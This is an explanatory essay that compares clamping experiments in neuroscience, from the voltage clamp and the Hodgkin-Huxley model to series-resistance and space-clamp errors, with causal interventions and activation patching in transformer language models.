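# What clamping experiments reveal and distort, from voltage clamp to transformer interventions

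## What it means to clamp a variable

Clamping a variable means holding it at a chosen value regardless of what would normally set it. Physiologists began doing this to the voltage across nerve cell membranes in the late 1940s, and much of what biologists know about how nerve impulses arise comes from their technique, the voltage clamp. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, now do something similar to language models. They overwrite an internal quantity while the model processes a text and see how the output changes. The term is also used in the theory of causation, where *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) explains a "perfect intervention" as one that clamps a variable to a given value.

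Researchers clamp a variable because observation alone is not enough to tell which part does what in a system whose parts drive one another. According to *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (2023), when two neurons tend to fire together, one may be driving the other, a common input may be driving both, or the correlation may be a side effect of the analyst's correction for something else.

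Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, give a small example of two circuits that can be distinguished by silencing a brain area but not by recording more trials. Two areas, A and B, are each either active or silent on a given trial. In the feedforward circuit, outside input switches A on with probability p₀, and A always switches B on. In the recurrent circuit, each area has its own independent input, which arrives with the lower probability p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀), and each area always switches on the other. Both circuits produce the same record, with both areas active on a fraction p₀ of trials and both silent on the rest, so no number of trials could distinguish them. Forcing B to be silent leaves A's activity unchanged in the feedforward circuit, but reduces it to p₁ in the recurrent one because B can no longer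 switch A on. If p₀ is one half, A is active with B silenced on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and about 29% in the recurrent one.

Sourmpis and colleagues also built a fuller version, with two simulated circuits of 500 spiking neurons that behave almost identically when undisturbed, though only one has connections from B back to A. They then trained artificial networks to imitate recordings from these circuits. A generic network matched the undisturbed trials slightly better than a network with biological constraints, such as inhibitory cells acting only within their own area. But when the experimenters silenced or stimulated B, the generic network's predictions of the change in how often A became active were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained network. A network can therefore fit undisturbed behaviour well even when its mechanism is badly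 wrong.

### A neuron and a transformer in brief

A thin membrane encloses each neuron and keeps ions (electrically charged atoms) at different concentrations inside and outside. The difference in electrical potential between the two sides is the membrane voltage. At rest the inside is negative, and the textbook chapter *Voltage Clamp* (Henley, 2021) uses a resting value of −65 millivolts. Ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins that form pores. Many channels are voltage-gated, meaning the voltage determines whether they open. Because ions are charged, their crossing also changes the voltage.

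This loop makes it hard to understand a neuron from a recording of its voltage alone. Once the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. *Quantifying the Relative Contributions of Divisive and Subtractive Feedback to Rhythm Generation* describes this inward current as fast positive feedback. Two slower processes counteract it. The sodium channels inactivate, and potassium channels open and let positive charge out. Together, all these channels produce and shape the action potential, the brief spike of voltage with which neurons signal.

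Holding the voltage fixed breaks the loop in which voltage and current change each other. In Henley's example, the experimenter chooses a target of 0 millivolts, and a feedback amplifier supplies whatever current is needed to reach and hold it. The sodium channels open as usual and sodium flows in, but the amplifier passes an equal and opposite current, so the voltage doesn't change. The experimenter measures this injected current to infer the flow of ions through the membrane. If the amplifier passes negative current for 2 milliseconds, positive ions were flowing inward for 2 milliseconds.

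A transformer, the type of network behind current AI chatbots, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position in the text. The residual stream is a running sum. Each later component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, small networks that transform the information at a single position. In a language model, the heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those into probabilities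 for the next token.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. This makes it easier to work out how much each component's term adds to the logit of a given token. Normalization complicates the calculation because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so removing one component changes the divisor for all the others. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because, for a fixed input, most of it comes down to a rescaling. In *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of how a language model reacts to the loss of a layer, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) calculate each layer's contribution with the divisor held at its value from the undisturbed run. Holding the divisor fixed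 is already a small clamp, though it is easy to overlook.

A neuron's channels all affect one another through the voltage they share. In a transformer, by contrast, influence within a single pass through the network runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so only components downstream of a deleted part can make up for its loss.

### Replacing a cause with a constant

The standard notation for an intervention comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) starts from a model in which every variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

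Setting a variable to a value is different from observing it at that value. Without intervention, A is silent on every trial where B is silent in both of the two-area circuits above. When an experimenter switches B off, A remains active on 50% of trials in one circuit and 29% in the other.

Rubenstein and colleagues apply this idea to systems in continuous motion, using the example of two masses connected by springs. If someone forces the first mass to swing in a chosen rhythm, the equation that used to govern it no longer applies. The second mass still obeys its own equation, which depends on the first mass's position. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, clamping a variable removes the arrows into it but leaves the arrows out of it.

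They add that perfect interventions generally can't be achieved in the real world. An experimenter can only push the variable towards its target, and the intervention approaches perfection as the push becomes strong enough to overwhelm all other influences. The voltage clamp is approximate in this way, since the amplifier leaves the cell's own currents in place and has to counteract them. In a transformer, a perfect intervention is possible because a program can overwrite the numbers, and later layers then compute from the new ones.

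The experimenter still has to choose what to write in place of the original values. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several options, including zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on a different text. They consider the average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning inside the network. They mostly prefer values from a different text, because a well-chosen pair of texts differs in only one fact.

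### Total, direct and indirect effect

An experimenter who clamps a variable also has to decide how to treat the other variables. The total effect is the change in the output when the experimenter alters the variable and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter alters the variable but holds everything else at its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the experimenter leaves the variable alone and gives the others the values they would have taken if it had changed.

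Direct and indirect effects can point in opposite directions. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy. Pregnancy encourages thrombosis, so the pill's direct effect raises the risk and its indirect effect lowers it. The total effect depends on how likely the women in the study were to become pregnant.

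A system with two parts illustrates the arithmetic. Its output is a + b, where a is normally 1 and b follows the rule b = 0.7(1 − a). In the undisturbed system, b is 0 and the output is 1. Deleting a, by setting it to 0, raises b to 0.7, so the output falls only to 0.7. Deleting a with b frozen at its original value of 0 reduces the output to 0.

| What the experimenter does | a | b | Output | Change from normal |
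|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Deletes a, leaves b free | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 (total effect) |
| Deletes a, freezes b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (direct effect) |
| Keeps a, sets b to 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.7 (indirect effect) |

The effects of the two deletions differ by 0.7. This difference is the compensation, meaning the change elsewhere in the system that offsets part of the intervention. The direct effect (−1) and the indirect effect (+0.7) add up to the total effect (−0.3). Deleting b alone does nothing, since it is already 0, so an experimenter who removed the parts one at a time would rate a as modestly useful and b as useless. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a more extreme case, in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so disabling just one has no effect.

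The subtraction measures the size of the compensation but doesn't show how it arises. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy circuits in which a second term is added to a signal x. In one circuit, the second term always equals −x and so cancels the signal. In the other, it stays at zero until x is deleted, then supplies the missing amount. Deleting x leaves the output of both circuits unchanged, but if the second term is frozen first, both outputs drop by the full value of x. To tell the circuits apart, one has to check whether the second term is cancelling the signal or is zero before intervening on x.

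The sum comes out neatly only because the example is linear. In nonlinear systems, the direct effect depends on the values at which the other variables are held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin whenever he is given a certain drug, and only then, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If an experimenter holds his aspirin at its level before treatment, which is none, the drug does nothing, but if the experimenter holds it at some chosen dose, the drug works. Pearl calls the effect at the patient's original value the natural direct effect, and the effect at a chosen value the controlled direct effect.

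In medicine the natural version is hard to measure because it requires testing the same person both with and without treatment, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. In a transformer, measuring it takes two runs on the same text. McGrath and colleagues point out that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed here, because the experimenter knows every parameter, can read every variable and can intervene as often as needed. However, nobody knows what the variables mean.

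### Two uses of a clamp

Clamping a while leaving b free fixes the suspected cause and lets the rest of the system respond, whereas clamping b fixes the pathway through which the response would come. The two clamps mislead in opposite ways, but they are easy to confuse because the physical act may be the same.

Holding the suspected cause fixed shows what would happen if a part were gone, which is often what the experimenter wants to know. In Pearl's example, a drug gives people headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. Anyone who wants to know how much the drug helps the population as it now behaves needs the total effect, including the aspirin's. But the total effect can greatly understate what a part was doing in the intact system, because other parts may compensate for its loss. The 0.7 in the example is realistic, since McGrath and colleagues found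 that when they deleted attention layers in the middle of a language model, changes downstream restored about 70% of the loss. They conclude that measuring the total effect of a deletion is not enough without also examining what changed downstream.

The action potential clamp is a clear biological example of holding the pathway. *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique* (Horváth, Szentandrássy and colleagues, 2022) reviews its use in heart muscle cells. The experimenter first records a cell's own action potential, then plays it back to the same cell as the command voltage. At this stage the amplifier supplies almost no current, because the cell is already producing that voltage. The experimenter then blocks one type of channel with a drug. The amplifier now has to supply the missing current, and its trace is the mirror image of the current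 the blocked channels carried. If the voltage had been free to change, the block could have altered the shape of the action potential and, through it, the current in every other voltage-gated channel.

In Pearl's terms, this holds a pathway in the natural way, on the course it would have taken anyway, whereas a step to 0 millivolts holds it in the controlled way. The same apparatus can also be used to study how voltage opens channels, in which case voltage is the suspected cause. If the experimenter wants to know what one type of channel contributes, voltage is instead the pathway by which the other channels would react.

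A transformer allows finer interventions than a cell with a single voltage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, in which a change to one component reaches only one chosen later component. They recommend it for distinguishing two cases that give the same result when whole components are overwritten. In the first, a component affects the output entirely through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, while the second component receives the same signal and boosts or cancels part of it.

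Holding the pathway fixed hides compensation. Someone who saw only the deletion with b frozen would expect the output to vanish without a, but 70% of it survives when b is free to respond. The clamp also puts the system in a state it never reaches by itself. In the example, b equals 0.7 whenever a is 0, so the combination of a = 0 and b = 0, which yields the direct effect, occurs only under the clamp.

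## The voltage clamp and the action potential, 1947 to 1952

The loop between voltage and ion channels runs too fast to follow by watching. In the squid giant axon, the nerve fibre in which physiologists worked out the loop, an impulse can be over in less than a millisecond, and an experimenter can't stop it halfway. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon*, gave axons brief shocks of different strengths and then left the voltage alone. If the shock raised the voltage by less than about 12 to 15 millivolts, the voltage fell back to rest. After a larger shock, it rose to a full impulse of about 100 millivolts. It could linger only at the threshold, in an unstable balance. Nobody could therefore study a free membrane at, say, 40 millivolts above rest, because the voltage doesn't stay there.

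Kenneth Cole, an American trained in physics and electrical engineering, and Howard Curtis showed in 1938 that the membrane's resistance falls to a few percent of its resting value during an impulse. Huxley (1996), in *Kenneth Stewart Cole*, calls this strong support for one part of Julius Bernstein's older theory, in which the membrane briefly lets all ions through and the voltage collapses to nearly zero. But in 1939 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working at Cambridge, put an electrode inside a squid axon and saw the voltage rise well past zero during an impulse, from about −45 millivolts to +40. Huxley (2002) recalls in *From overshoot to voltage clamp* that by 1947 Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had shown that sodium entering the axon causes this rise. Nobody had yet measured how the sodium flow depends on voltage and time.

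### Who built the first clamp

The squid axons in these experiments were 0.4 to 0.8 millimetres across, wide enough to hold a wire along their length. At the University of Chicago after the war, George Marmont made a long internal electrode that kept the voltage uniform along a stretch of axon, with a feedback circuit to control the current. Cole modified the circuit so that it could control the electrode's voltage instead. He and Marmont ran their first experiments in the summer of 1947. According to Huxley, Cole's modification produced the first voltage clamp, though Cole disliked the phrase.

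Marmont strongly preferred the first mode, the current clamp, which fixes the current and lets the voltage vary. Huxley thinks this preference was largely why Cole contributed little to the advances that followed. Fixing the current leaves the feedback loop between voltage and channels intact. Cole did get one important result from the voltage mode. The current changed smoothly with voltage, although over one range, which Huxley describes as a region of instability, a higher voltage produced more inward current.

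Cole told Hodgkin about the experiments in a letter that year and gave him the details when Hodgkin visited in the spring of 1948. Hodgkin had already been thinking of making a voltage clamp himself. He noticed that the current in the American records began after a delay, which didn't fit Huxley's simulations. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, he and Huxley guessed that slow electronics caused the delay, possibly because of series resistance, the resistance between electrode and membrane. Their own later records also showed the conductances rising with a delay, so the membrane itself probably caused at least some of the delay in the American records.

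Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the voltage clamp. *The Long Journey* describes Marmont as setting out to develop the feedback system, while the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation credits Cole. Hodgkin and colleagues cited both men as the basis of their method. Hodgkin and Huxley shared the 1963 Nobel Prize with John Eccles. Cole was left out, though a history by the Marine Biological Laboratory notes that Hodgkin and Huxley both named him in their lectures. Huxley's division of the credit is probably the fairest, and he had a little to lose by it. He credited Cole and Marmont with the first working instrument and the British group with the analysis that came from it.

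### Reading the current at a fixed voltage

Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz built their voltage clamp at the marine laboratory in Plymouth and used it in the summers of 1948 and 1949. Cole had controlled the voltage of the same electrode that delivered the current, but current polarizes an electrode, so its voltage did not reliably match the membrane's. Hodgkin and his colleagues therefore used separate wires to measure the voltage and carry the current. They wound the two silver wires, each 20 micrometres thick, around a fine glass capillary and pushed this two to three centimetres down the axon. Partitions outside the axon let them collect current from only a central stretch.

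In seven of the later experiments, they also compensated for series resistance by feeding a signal proportional to the current back into the amplifier. They did this cautiously because too much compensation makes the overall feedback positive, and the amplifier would then probably destroy the membrane.

The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so its voltage V changes at a rate that depends on the difference between the current the amplifier supplies and the current the ions carry away:

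C dV/dt = I(injected) − I(ionic)

Here C is the membrane's capacity, and ionic current is positive when positive charge flows outward. The 1952 papers reverse the signs of both voltage and current. This is such an obstacle for students that Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, uses versions he converted to the modern convention.

While the clamp holds the voltage constant, dV/dt is zero, so the injected current equals the ionic current. For about the first 50 microseconds after a voltage step, for example to 65 millivolts above rest, the injected current also includes a surge that charges the membrane.

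In one axon at about 4 °C, raising the membrane voltage by 65 millivolts produced an inward current that peaked at 0.6 milliamperes per square centimetre, followed by an outward current of 1.3. Lowering the voltage by the same amount produced only about 0.03. The inward current is surprising because raising the voltage across an ordinary resistor would drive current outward. Dividing the peak inward current by the membrane's capacity shows that, without the amplifier, it would have raised the voltage at 750 volts per second. Hodgkin and colleagues note that this rate is of the same order as the steepest rise of a real impulse.

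They could also compare the clamp results with measurements from an unclamped membrane. Shortly after a brief shock, the injected current is zero, so the ionic current must equal −C dV/dt and can be calculated from the slope of the voltage. In one unclamped axon, the calculated current changed direction at 12 and 110 millivolts above rest. In another axon under the clamp, the early current changed direction at 12 and 106 millivolts. The comparison is rough because the current depends on time as well as voltage, but it suggests that the clamp was measuring the same process that drives the unclamped impulse.

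### Taking the sodium away

The amplifier measures only the total current. In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) investigated which ions carried it by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, a positive ion that served as an inert substitute. The inward current disappeared and an early hump of outward current took its place, while the late outward current shrank by only 15 to 20%. The inward current returned when they restored the sea water. These results make sense if sodium carries the early current, because with no sodium outside, sodium can only leave.

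They had a sharper test as well. At one particular voltage, the sodium potential, the electrical force on sodium exactly balances its tendency to diffuse inward, and the net sodium current is zero. The Nernst equation gives this voltage as

E(Na) = (RT/F) ln([Na] outside / [Na] inside)

where the factor RT/F, which depends only on temperature, was about 24 millivolts in these experiments. Reducing the outside sodium to a tenth should therefore lower the sodium potential by about 55 millivolts. Three measurements gave 54, 55 and 56. Reducing it to 30% should lower the potential by 28.9 millivolts, and the one measurement gave 30.

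The evidence that potassium carries the late current was less direct. This current barely depended on external sodium, it came at the right time to end the impulse, and tracer experiments in cuttlefish axons pointed to potassium.

To separate the two currents at every moment, Hodgkin and Huxley made three assumptions. Changing the solution leaves the potassium current alone. It multiplies the sodium current by a fixed number k without altering its shape. And the potassium current doesn't begin to change until the sodium current is about a third of the way to its peak. If I is the ionic current in sea water and I′ the current in the low-sodium solution, at the same voltage, then

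I = I(Na) + I(K)

I′ = k I(Na) + I(K)

Comparing the start of the two records gives k, since only the sodium current is changing then. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives I(Na) = (I − I′)/(1 − k), and the rest of I is the potassium current.

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that only the consistency of the results could justify these assumptions. The potassium curves had the same general shape at every voltage, as they should. But in some large voltage steps, the calculated sodium current reversed direction after about 2 milliseconds. They regarded this reversal as an error and attributed it to polarization and uncompensated series resistance.

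The clamp also settled whether the membrane's permeability depended on the voltage or the current, which change together in a free impulse. With the voltage fixed, lowering the sodium concentration outside the cell could turn the sodium current from inward to outward, but its time course stayed the same. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, the last paper of the series, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) concluded that voltage controlled the permeability.

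### The gates m, h and n

An ionic current depends on how easily the ions cross the membrane and on the force driving them. Dividing the sodium current by the difference between the membrane voltage and the sodium potential gives the sodium conductance, which measures only how easily the ions cross. The same calculation works for potassium.

When the voltage is raised and held constant, the sodium conductance climbs quickly but then declines. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) devoted a separate paper, *The dual effect of membrane potential on sodium conductance*, to this decline, called inactivation. The potassium conductance rises later, along an S-shaped curve, and stays high.

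For potassium, Hodgkin and Huxley introduced a variable n that runs between 0 and 1 and set the conductance equal to its maximum value times n⁴. The variable itself obeys

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β are rates that depend only on voltage. They chose the fourth power because the potassium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one. If n climbs from 0 as 1 − e^(−t), its fourth power starts almost flat and then steepens, whereas if n decays as e^(−t), its fourth power is e^(−4t), which is still a simple exponential. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement worth the extra complication.

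Hodgkin and Huxley's rate formulas give n a resting value of about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and the potassium conductance is at 1% of its maximum. If the clamp holds the voltage 100 millivolts higher, n rises towards 0.96 and the conductance towards 86% of its maximum.

The sodium conductance is its maximum value times m³h, where m and h are two separate variables. After a depolarizing step, m rises quickly and h falls more slowly, so the conductance peaks and then declines. Each variable follows an equation of the same form as the one for n, with its own pair of rates.

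Fixing the voltage made these equations easy to fit. During a free impulse, α and β change as the voltage changes, but under the clamp they are constant. Each variable therefore approaches its final value exponentially, and the experimenter can read off that value and the speed of the approach. Repeating this at a dozen or so voltages shows how α and β depend on voltage.

### Releasing the voltage

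The full model puts the pieces back into the equation for the membrane, together with a small constant leak:

C dV/dt = I(injected) − G(K) n⁴ (V − E(K)) − G(Na) m³h (V − E(Na)) − G(leak) (V − E(leak))

Each G is a maximum conductance, except the leak's, which is constant. Hodgkin and Huxley first checked that the equation reproduced the clamp currents. It did, except that the potassium conductance rose after too short a delay. This was a modest test, since they had fitted the equation to such currents.

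Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated how the voltage would change without the clamp. They set the injected current to zero, started the voltage 15 millivolts above rest and worked forward step by step. The calculated impulse had about the right height, shape and duration, but its peak was too sharp and it had a small hump on the way down that real impulses lack. For two other starting voltages, they stopped halfway through the falling phase because of the labour involved.

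An impulse that travels along the axon is harder to calculate, because each patch of membrane also receives current from its neighbours. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the impulse moves at a constant speed, guessed that speed and solved the equation. If the guess was too low or too high, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity. It returned to its resting value only when the speed was correct. Using the measured radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity of one axon at 18.5 °C, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The speed they measured in the same axon was 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

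The equations also reproduced behaviour that looks quite unlike a response to a voltage step. If an experimenter passes current that keeps the voltage below rest for a while and then stops the current, the axon fires. In the equations, the lowered voltage reduces n and removes inactivation, so when the voltage returns to rest, less potassium current flows out than usual and more sodium current flows in.

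This was a severe test because Hodgkin and Huxley took all the rates and conductances from clamp records and adjusted nothing to fit the impulse. They add that adjustment would have been extremely difficult, since one usually can't predict how changing one equation will alter the outcome. An axon normally stays 100 millivolts above rest for no more than a millisecond, but the clamp had held such voltages for 10 milliseconds or longer. The rates measured in those conditions still reproduced the impulse when the voltage was free to change, though with some misfits. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for one of these, a calculated exchange of potassium that was too large.

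### What the equations left open

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that n⁴ could represent four particles that must all be in place before potassium can pass. But they wrote that equations of a very different form would no doubt have described the clamp data equally well, and that the success of theirs was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, are sufficient to explain the impulse.

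Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to be careful, because an earlier model of theirs had produced a realistic action potential from wrong assumptions. After their first clamp experiments, they had assumed that sodium and potassium cross the membrane attached to carrier molecules and that the sodium current does not inactivate. They adjusted the model to match the total current under the clamp, and Huxley then computed an impulse that was, he says, "a good imitation of a real membrane action potential". Further experiments showed that the sodium current does inactivate. The carriers, being charged, should also have produced a large outward current before the inward one, but none appeared. Huxley concludes that a simulation with plausible results is not evidence that the theory behind it is correct. The 1952 model also reproduced the action potential, but it was better supported because the sodium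 and potassium currents had by then been measured separately.

Philosophers of science have since asked what sort of explanation the model gives. *Spark or Sound*, a 2026 paper on the debate over the physics of the nerve impulse, describes the clamp experiments as a test of whether the permeability changes are both necessary and sufficient for an impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley said they had established sufficiency. The best evidence for necessity is that a squid axon can't fire without external sodium, but this concerns only one ion and reveals little about what lets it through. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (2024) treats the model as part of one community's bio-electric account of the nerve signal, and argues that mutually incompatible approaches can jointly improve understanding. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory, Hodgkin and Huxley presented the equations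 in their Nobel lectures as "a first approximation" in the search for the actual mechanism.

*From squid giant axon to automated patch-clamp* credits Hodgkin and Huxley with demonstrating that voltage-gated ion channels exist, whereas *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* says that none of their papers refers to ion channels. Huxley recalled in 2002 that they had interpreted their results in terms of channels that voltage opens and closes. The 1952 text is vaguer and describes charged particles that let sodium pass when they occupy certain sites in the membrane.

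Direct evidence for channels needed other methods. In the 1970s Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann introduced the patch clamp, which seals a glass pipette a few micrometres wide against the membrane and can record the current through a single channel. Geneticists later identified the channel proteins through their genes. Hodgkin and Huxley had reasoned that any voltage-sensitive part of the membrane must carry a large charge, and that its movement should produce a small current. They saw no sign of one in 1952 and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few percent of the sodium current. Experimenters now record such currents with the voltage clamp. *Voltage clamp techniques*, by Halliwell, Plant and colleagues, describes how they do this by studying the part of the capacity current that comes from channels opening and closing.

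## When the voltage was not really held: series resistance and space clamp

Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz had found that the current under the clamp changes smoothly, but in the late 1950s Ichiji Tasaki and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health found abrupt changes in clamped axons from American squid. In *Discrete Threshold and Repetitive Responses in the Squid Axon Under 'Voltage-Clamp'*, Tasaki and Bak (1958) raised the voltage by 15 to 35 millivolts and saw repeated surges of inward current, about a millisecond apart, much like the train of impulses that an unclamped axon can fire. When they gradually reduced the step, the surges vanished all at once. This was unexpected because the clamp is supposed to break the loop between voltage and sodium channels that gives an axon its threshold.

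Steps above 40 or 50 millivolts produced, instead of the surges, a single smooth wave like the British one, but with a peak four to nine times as large.

### The dispute over the squid axon

Tasaki and Bak knew that the surges might be an artifact and tried several ways to get rid of them. In more than 30 axons they increased the strength of the feedback as far as their equipment allowed, but the surges remained. Compensating for series resistance made them smaller but didn't stop them. Impulses might have been leaking in from the ends of the axon, where the clamp had no control, so they numbed the ends with urethane, but the surges continued. Urethane on the middle stretch stopped the surges within a minute. Another American group, whose instrument resembled the British one, got similar records.

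Tasaki and Spyropoulos (1958), in *Nonuniform Response in the Squid Axon Membrane Under 'Voltage-Clamp'*, found that cooling the middle of the axon slowed the surges, but cooling the ends had no clear effect. The surges therefore came from the stretch the clamp was meant to control. They then pushed a fine glass electrode through the side of the axon until its tip lay just beneath the membrane, and compared its reading with that of the clamp's own electrode. During steps of 20 to 35 millivolts, the clamp's electrode showed a steady voltage while the voltage at the membrane swung by 70 to 90 millivolts, nearly as much as in a full impulse. The pattern differed from spot to spot. With steps below 15 millivolts the membrane followed the command, and above 50 millivolts the deviations became smaller again.

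So some patches of membrane were firing while others rested. This happened in the region of instability that Cole's clamp had revealed. If the voltage of one patch drifts slightly above that of its neighbours, more sodium enters there and raises it further. The amplifier responds only to the voltage at its own electrode and can keep that voltage constant while one side of the axon rises and the other falls. Tasaki and Spyropoulos compare the electrode's position to the node of a standing wave, a point that stays still while the wave moves around it.

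They took the patches to be a property of nerve membrane, which they thought tended strongly towards one of two stable states, active or resting. In *Voltage Clamp Behavior of Iron-Nitric Acid System*, Tasaki and Bak strengthened the analogy with a non-living system by clamping an iron wire in nitric acid, which behaved much like the nerve. But the microelectrode result also weakens the surges as evidence against the British records. If the membrane is swinging by 90 millivolts, it isn't clamped, and Hodgkin and Huxley's own equations predict all-or-none responses from a membrane left partly free. Even a uniform membrane would run away like this if the electrode couldn't supply current evenly along its length.

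Tasaki and Spyropoulos describe their silver wire as inadequate for the strong currents a squid axon needs. A length of wire serving one square centimetre of membrane had a resistance of 50 to 70 ohms at its surface, so a surge of one milliampere would change the voltage there by 50 to 70 millivolts. Feedback can correct for such a drop only if it is equal all along the wire. They still didn't think the electrode was the essential cause of the repeated surges, since a toad nerve clamped with a better electrode also gave them, and cooling changed their rhythm in the squid. The toad result is the stronger evidence, because cooling slows the channels and so would slow the surges whatever set them off.

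Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Hodgkin had meanwhile eliminated some inward surges by shortening the stretches of axon outside the measured region. They regarded these surges as impulses travelling in from the ends. Tasaki and Spyropoulos suspected that some were the same surges they themselves were studying, and that the shortening had also made the middle of the axon less responsive.

Cole and his colleague John Moore answered in 1960. They measured the voltage with a glass micropipette and used a low-resistance current electrode, keeping the voltage constant to within a few millivolts along most of the clamped stretch. In their best axons the currents were several times larger than those of 1952, as Tasaki's had been, but they were smooth. Cole and Moore attributed the occasional remaining distortions to barely adequate control and saw no reason to doubt the general form of the early measurements.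 The smooth currents are good evidence that the patches were not a property of the membrane, because better electrodes should not have removed such patches.

### Current times resistance

Even a uniform voltage may differ from the one the experimenter asked for. In the most common form of clamp today, the whole-cell patch clamp, a single glass pipette with a tip about a micrometre wide both measures the voltage and delivers the current. As Halliwell and colleagues explain, the pipette's resistance, usually a few megohms, then lies between the amplifier and the membrane. By Ohm's law, a current I through a series resistance R causes a voltage drop of I × R, so the membrane sits at

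V(membrane) = V(command) − I R

where outward current is positive. If 2 nanoamperes flow inward through 5 megohms, the error is 10 millivolts. A cell commanded to −40 millivolts is really at −30. Some experimenters leave the patch of membrane under the pipette in place and make it leaky with an antibiotic, which preserves the contents of the cell but makes the resistance two to three times higher. The same current would then produce an error of 20 to 30 millivolts.

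The error from series resistance rises and falls with the current, so it is harder to subtract than a constant offset and is largest at the peak, usually the part of the record that interests the experimenter. Tasaki and Bak give the series resistance of the squid axon as about 5 ohms for a square centimetre of membrane. At that value, the inward current of 0.6 milliamperes in one of the cold British axons would produce an error of only 3 millivolts. Tasaki and Spyropoulos worked at room temperature and recorded 7 to 10 milliamperes, which would produce an error of 35 to 50 millivolts.

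Amplifiers can reduce the error with the kind of compensation that Hodgkin and colleagues used. Let R* be the experimenter's estimate of the series resistance and α the fraction to compensate. The amplifier adds αR*I to the command, and the membrane voltage becomes

V(membrane) = V(command) − (R − αR*) I

With a correct estimate and 80% compensation, an error of 10 millivolts shrinks to 2. Full compensation would remove it entirely, but rearranging the equation shows why nobody can safely go that far:

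I = (V(command) − V(membrane)) / (R − αR*)

As the bracket at the bottom approaches zero, the amplifier responds to even a small difference between the command and membrane voltages with a very large current. If the series resistance estimate is a little too high, the bracket turns negative and the amplifier drives the voltage away from its target. At 90% compensation, this happens if the estimate is 15% too high, since 0.9 × 1.15 is more than 1. A real amplifier also responds with a short delay, so it corrects for a current that has already changed. Halliwell and colleagues put the practical limit at 80 to 90%, beyond which the circuit oscillates.

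### Out along the dendrites

A neuron in the brain is too small to hold the kind of long wire used in a squid axon. Most of its input synapses are on its dendrites, thin branches that may extend hundreds of micrometres from the cell body. An electrode in the cell body holds the voltage there, but control weakens with distance. The recorded current therefore combines current from the well-controlled membrane nearby with current that has travelled along the branches from places at other voltages. Physiologists call voltage control over the whole cell a space clamp.

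Spruston, Jaffe and colleagues (1993), in *Voltage- and Space-Clamp Errors*, calculated how much of a synaptic signal is lost on the way. In their simplest model, the dendrites are a single cylinder one millimetre long and 1.6 micrometres thick. How far a steady voltage spreads along it depends on the length constant

λ = √(a R(m) / 2R(i))

where a is the cylinder's radius, R(m) is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and R(i) is the resistivity of the fluid inside. With their starting values, λ is one millimetre. If the electrode imposes a steady voltage change at one end of a cylinder of length l, a fraction 1/cosh(l/λ) of it reaches the other end, which here is 65%.

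Experimenters often fill cells with caesium, which blocks potassium channels and so raises the membrane's resistance. In the model, a tenfold rise in resistance brings the fraction to 95%. But caesium hardly helps with fast synaptic currents, because rapid voltage changes fade mainly through charging the membrane along the way, and blocking channels doesn't change the membrane's capacitance.

Signals weaken in both directions between a distant synapse and the cell body. The synaptic current changes the local voltage, but only part of this change reaches the cell body, where the amplifier counteracts it. The amplifier's correction then weakens on its way back to the synapse. The voltage there therefore drifts towards the value at which the synaptic current would stop, which also reduces the current itself. The larger the synaptic conductance, the further the voltage drifts and the greater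 the share of the signal that is lost.

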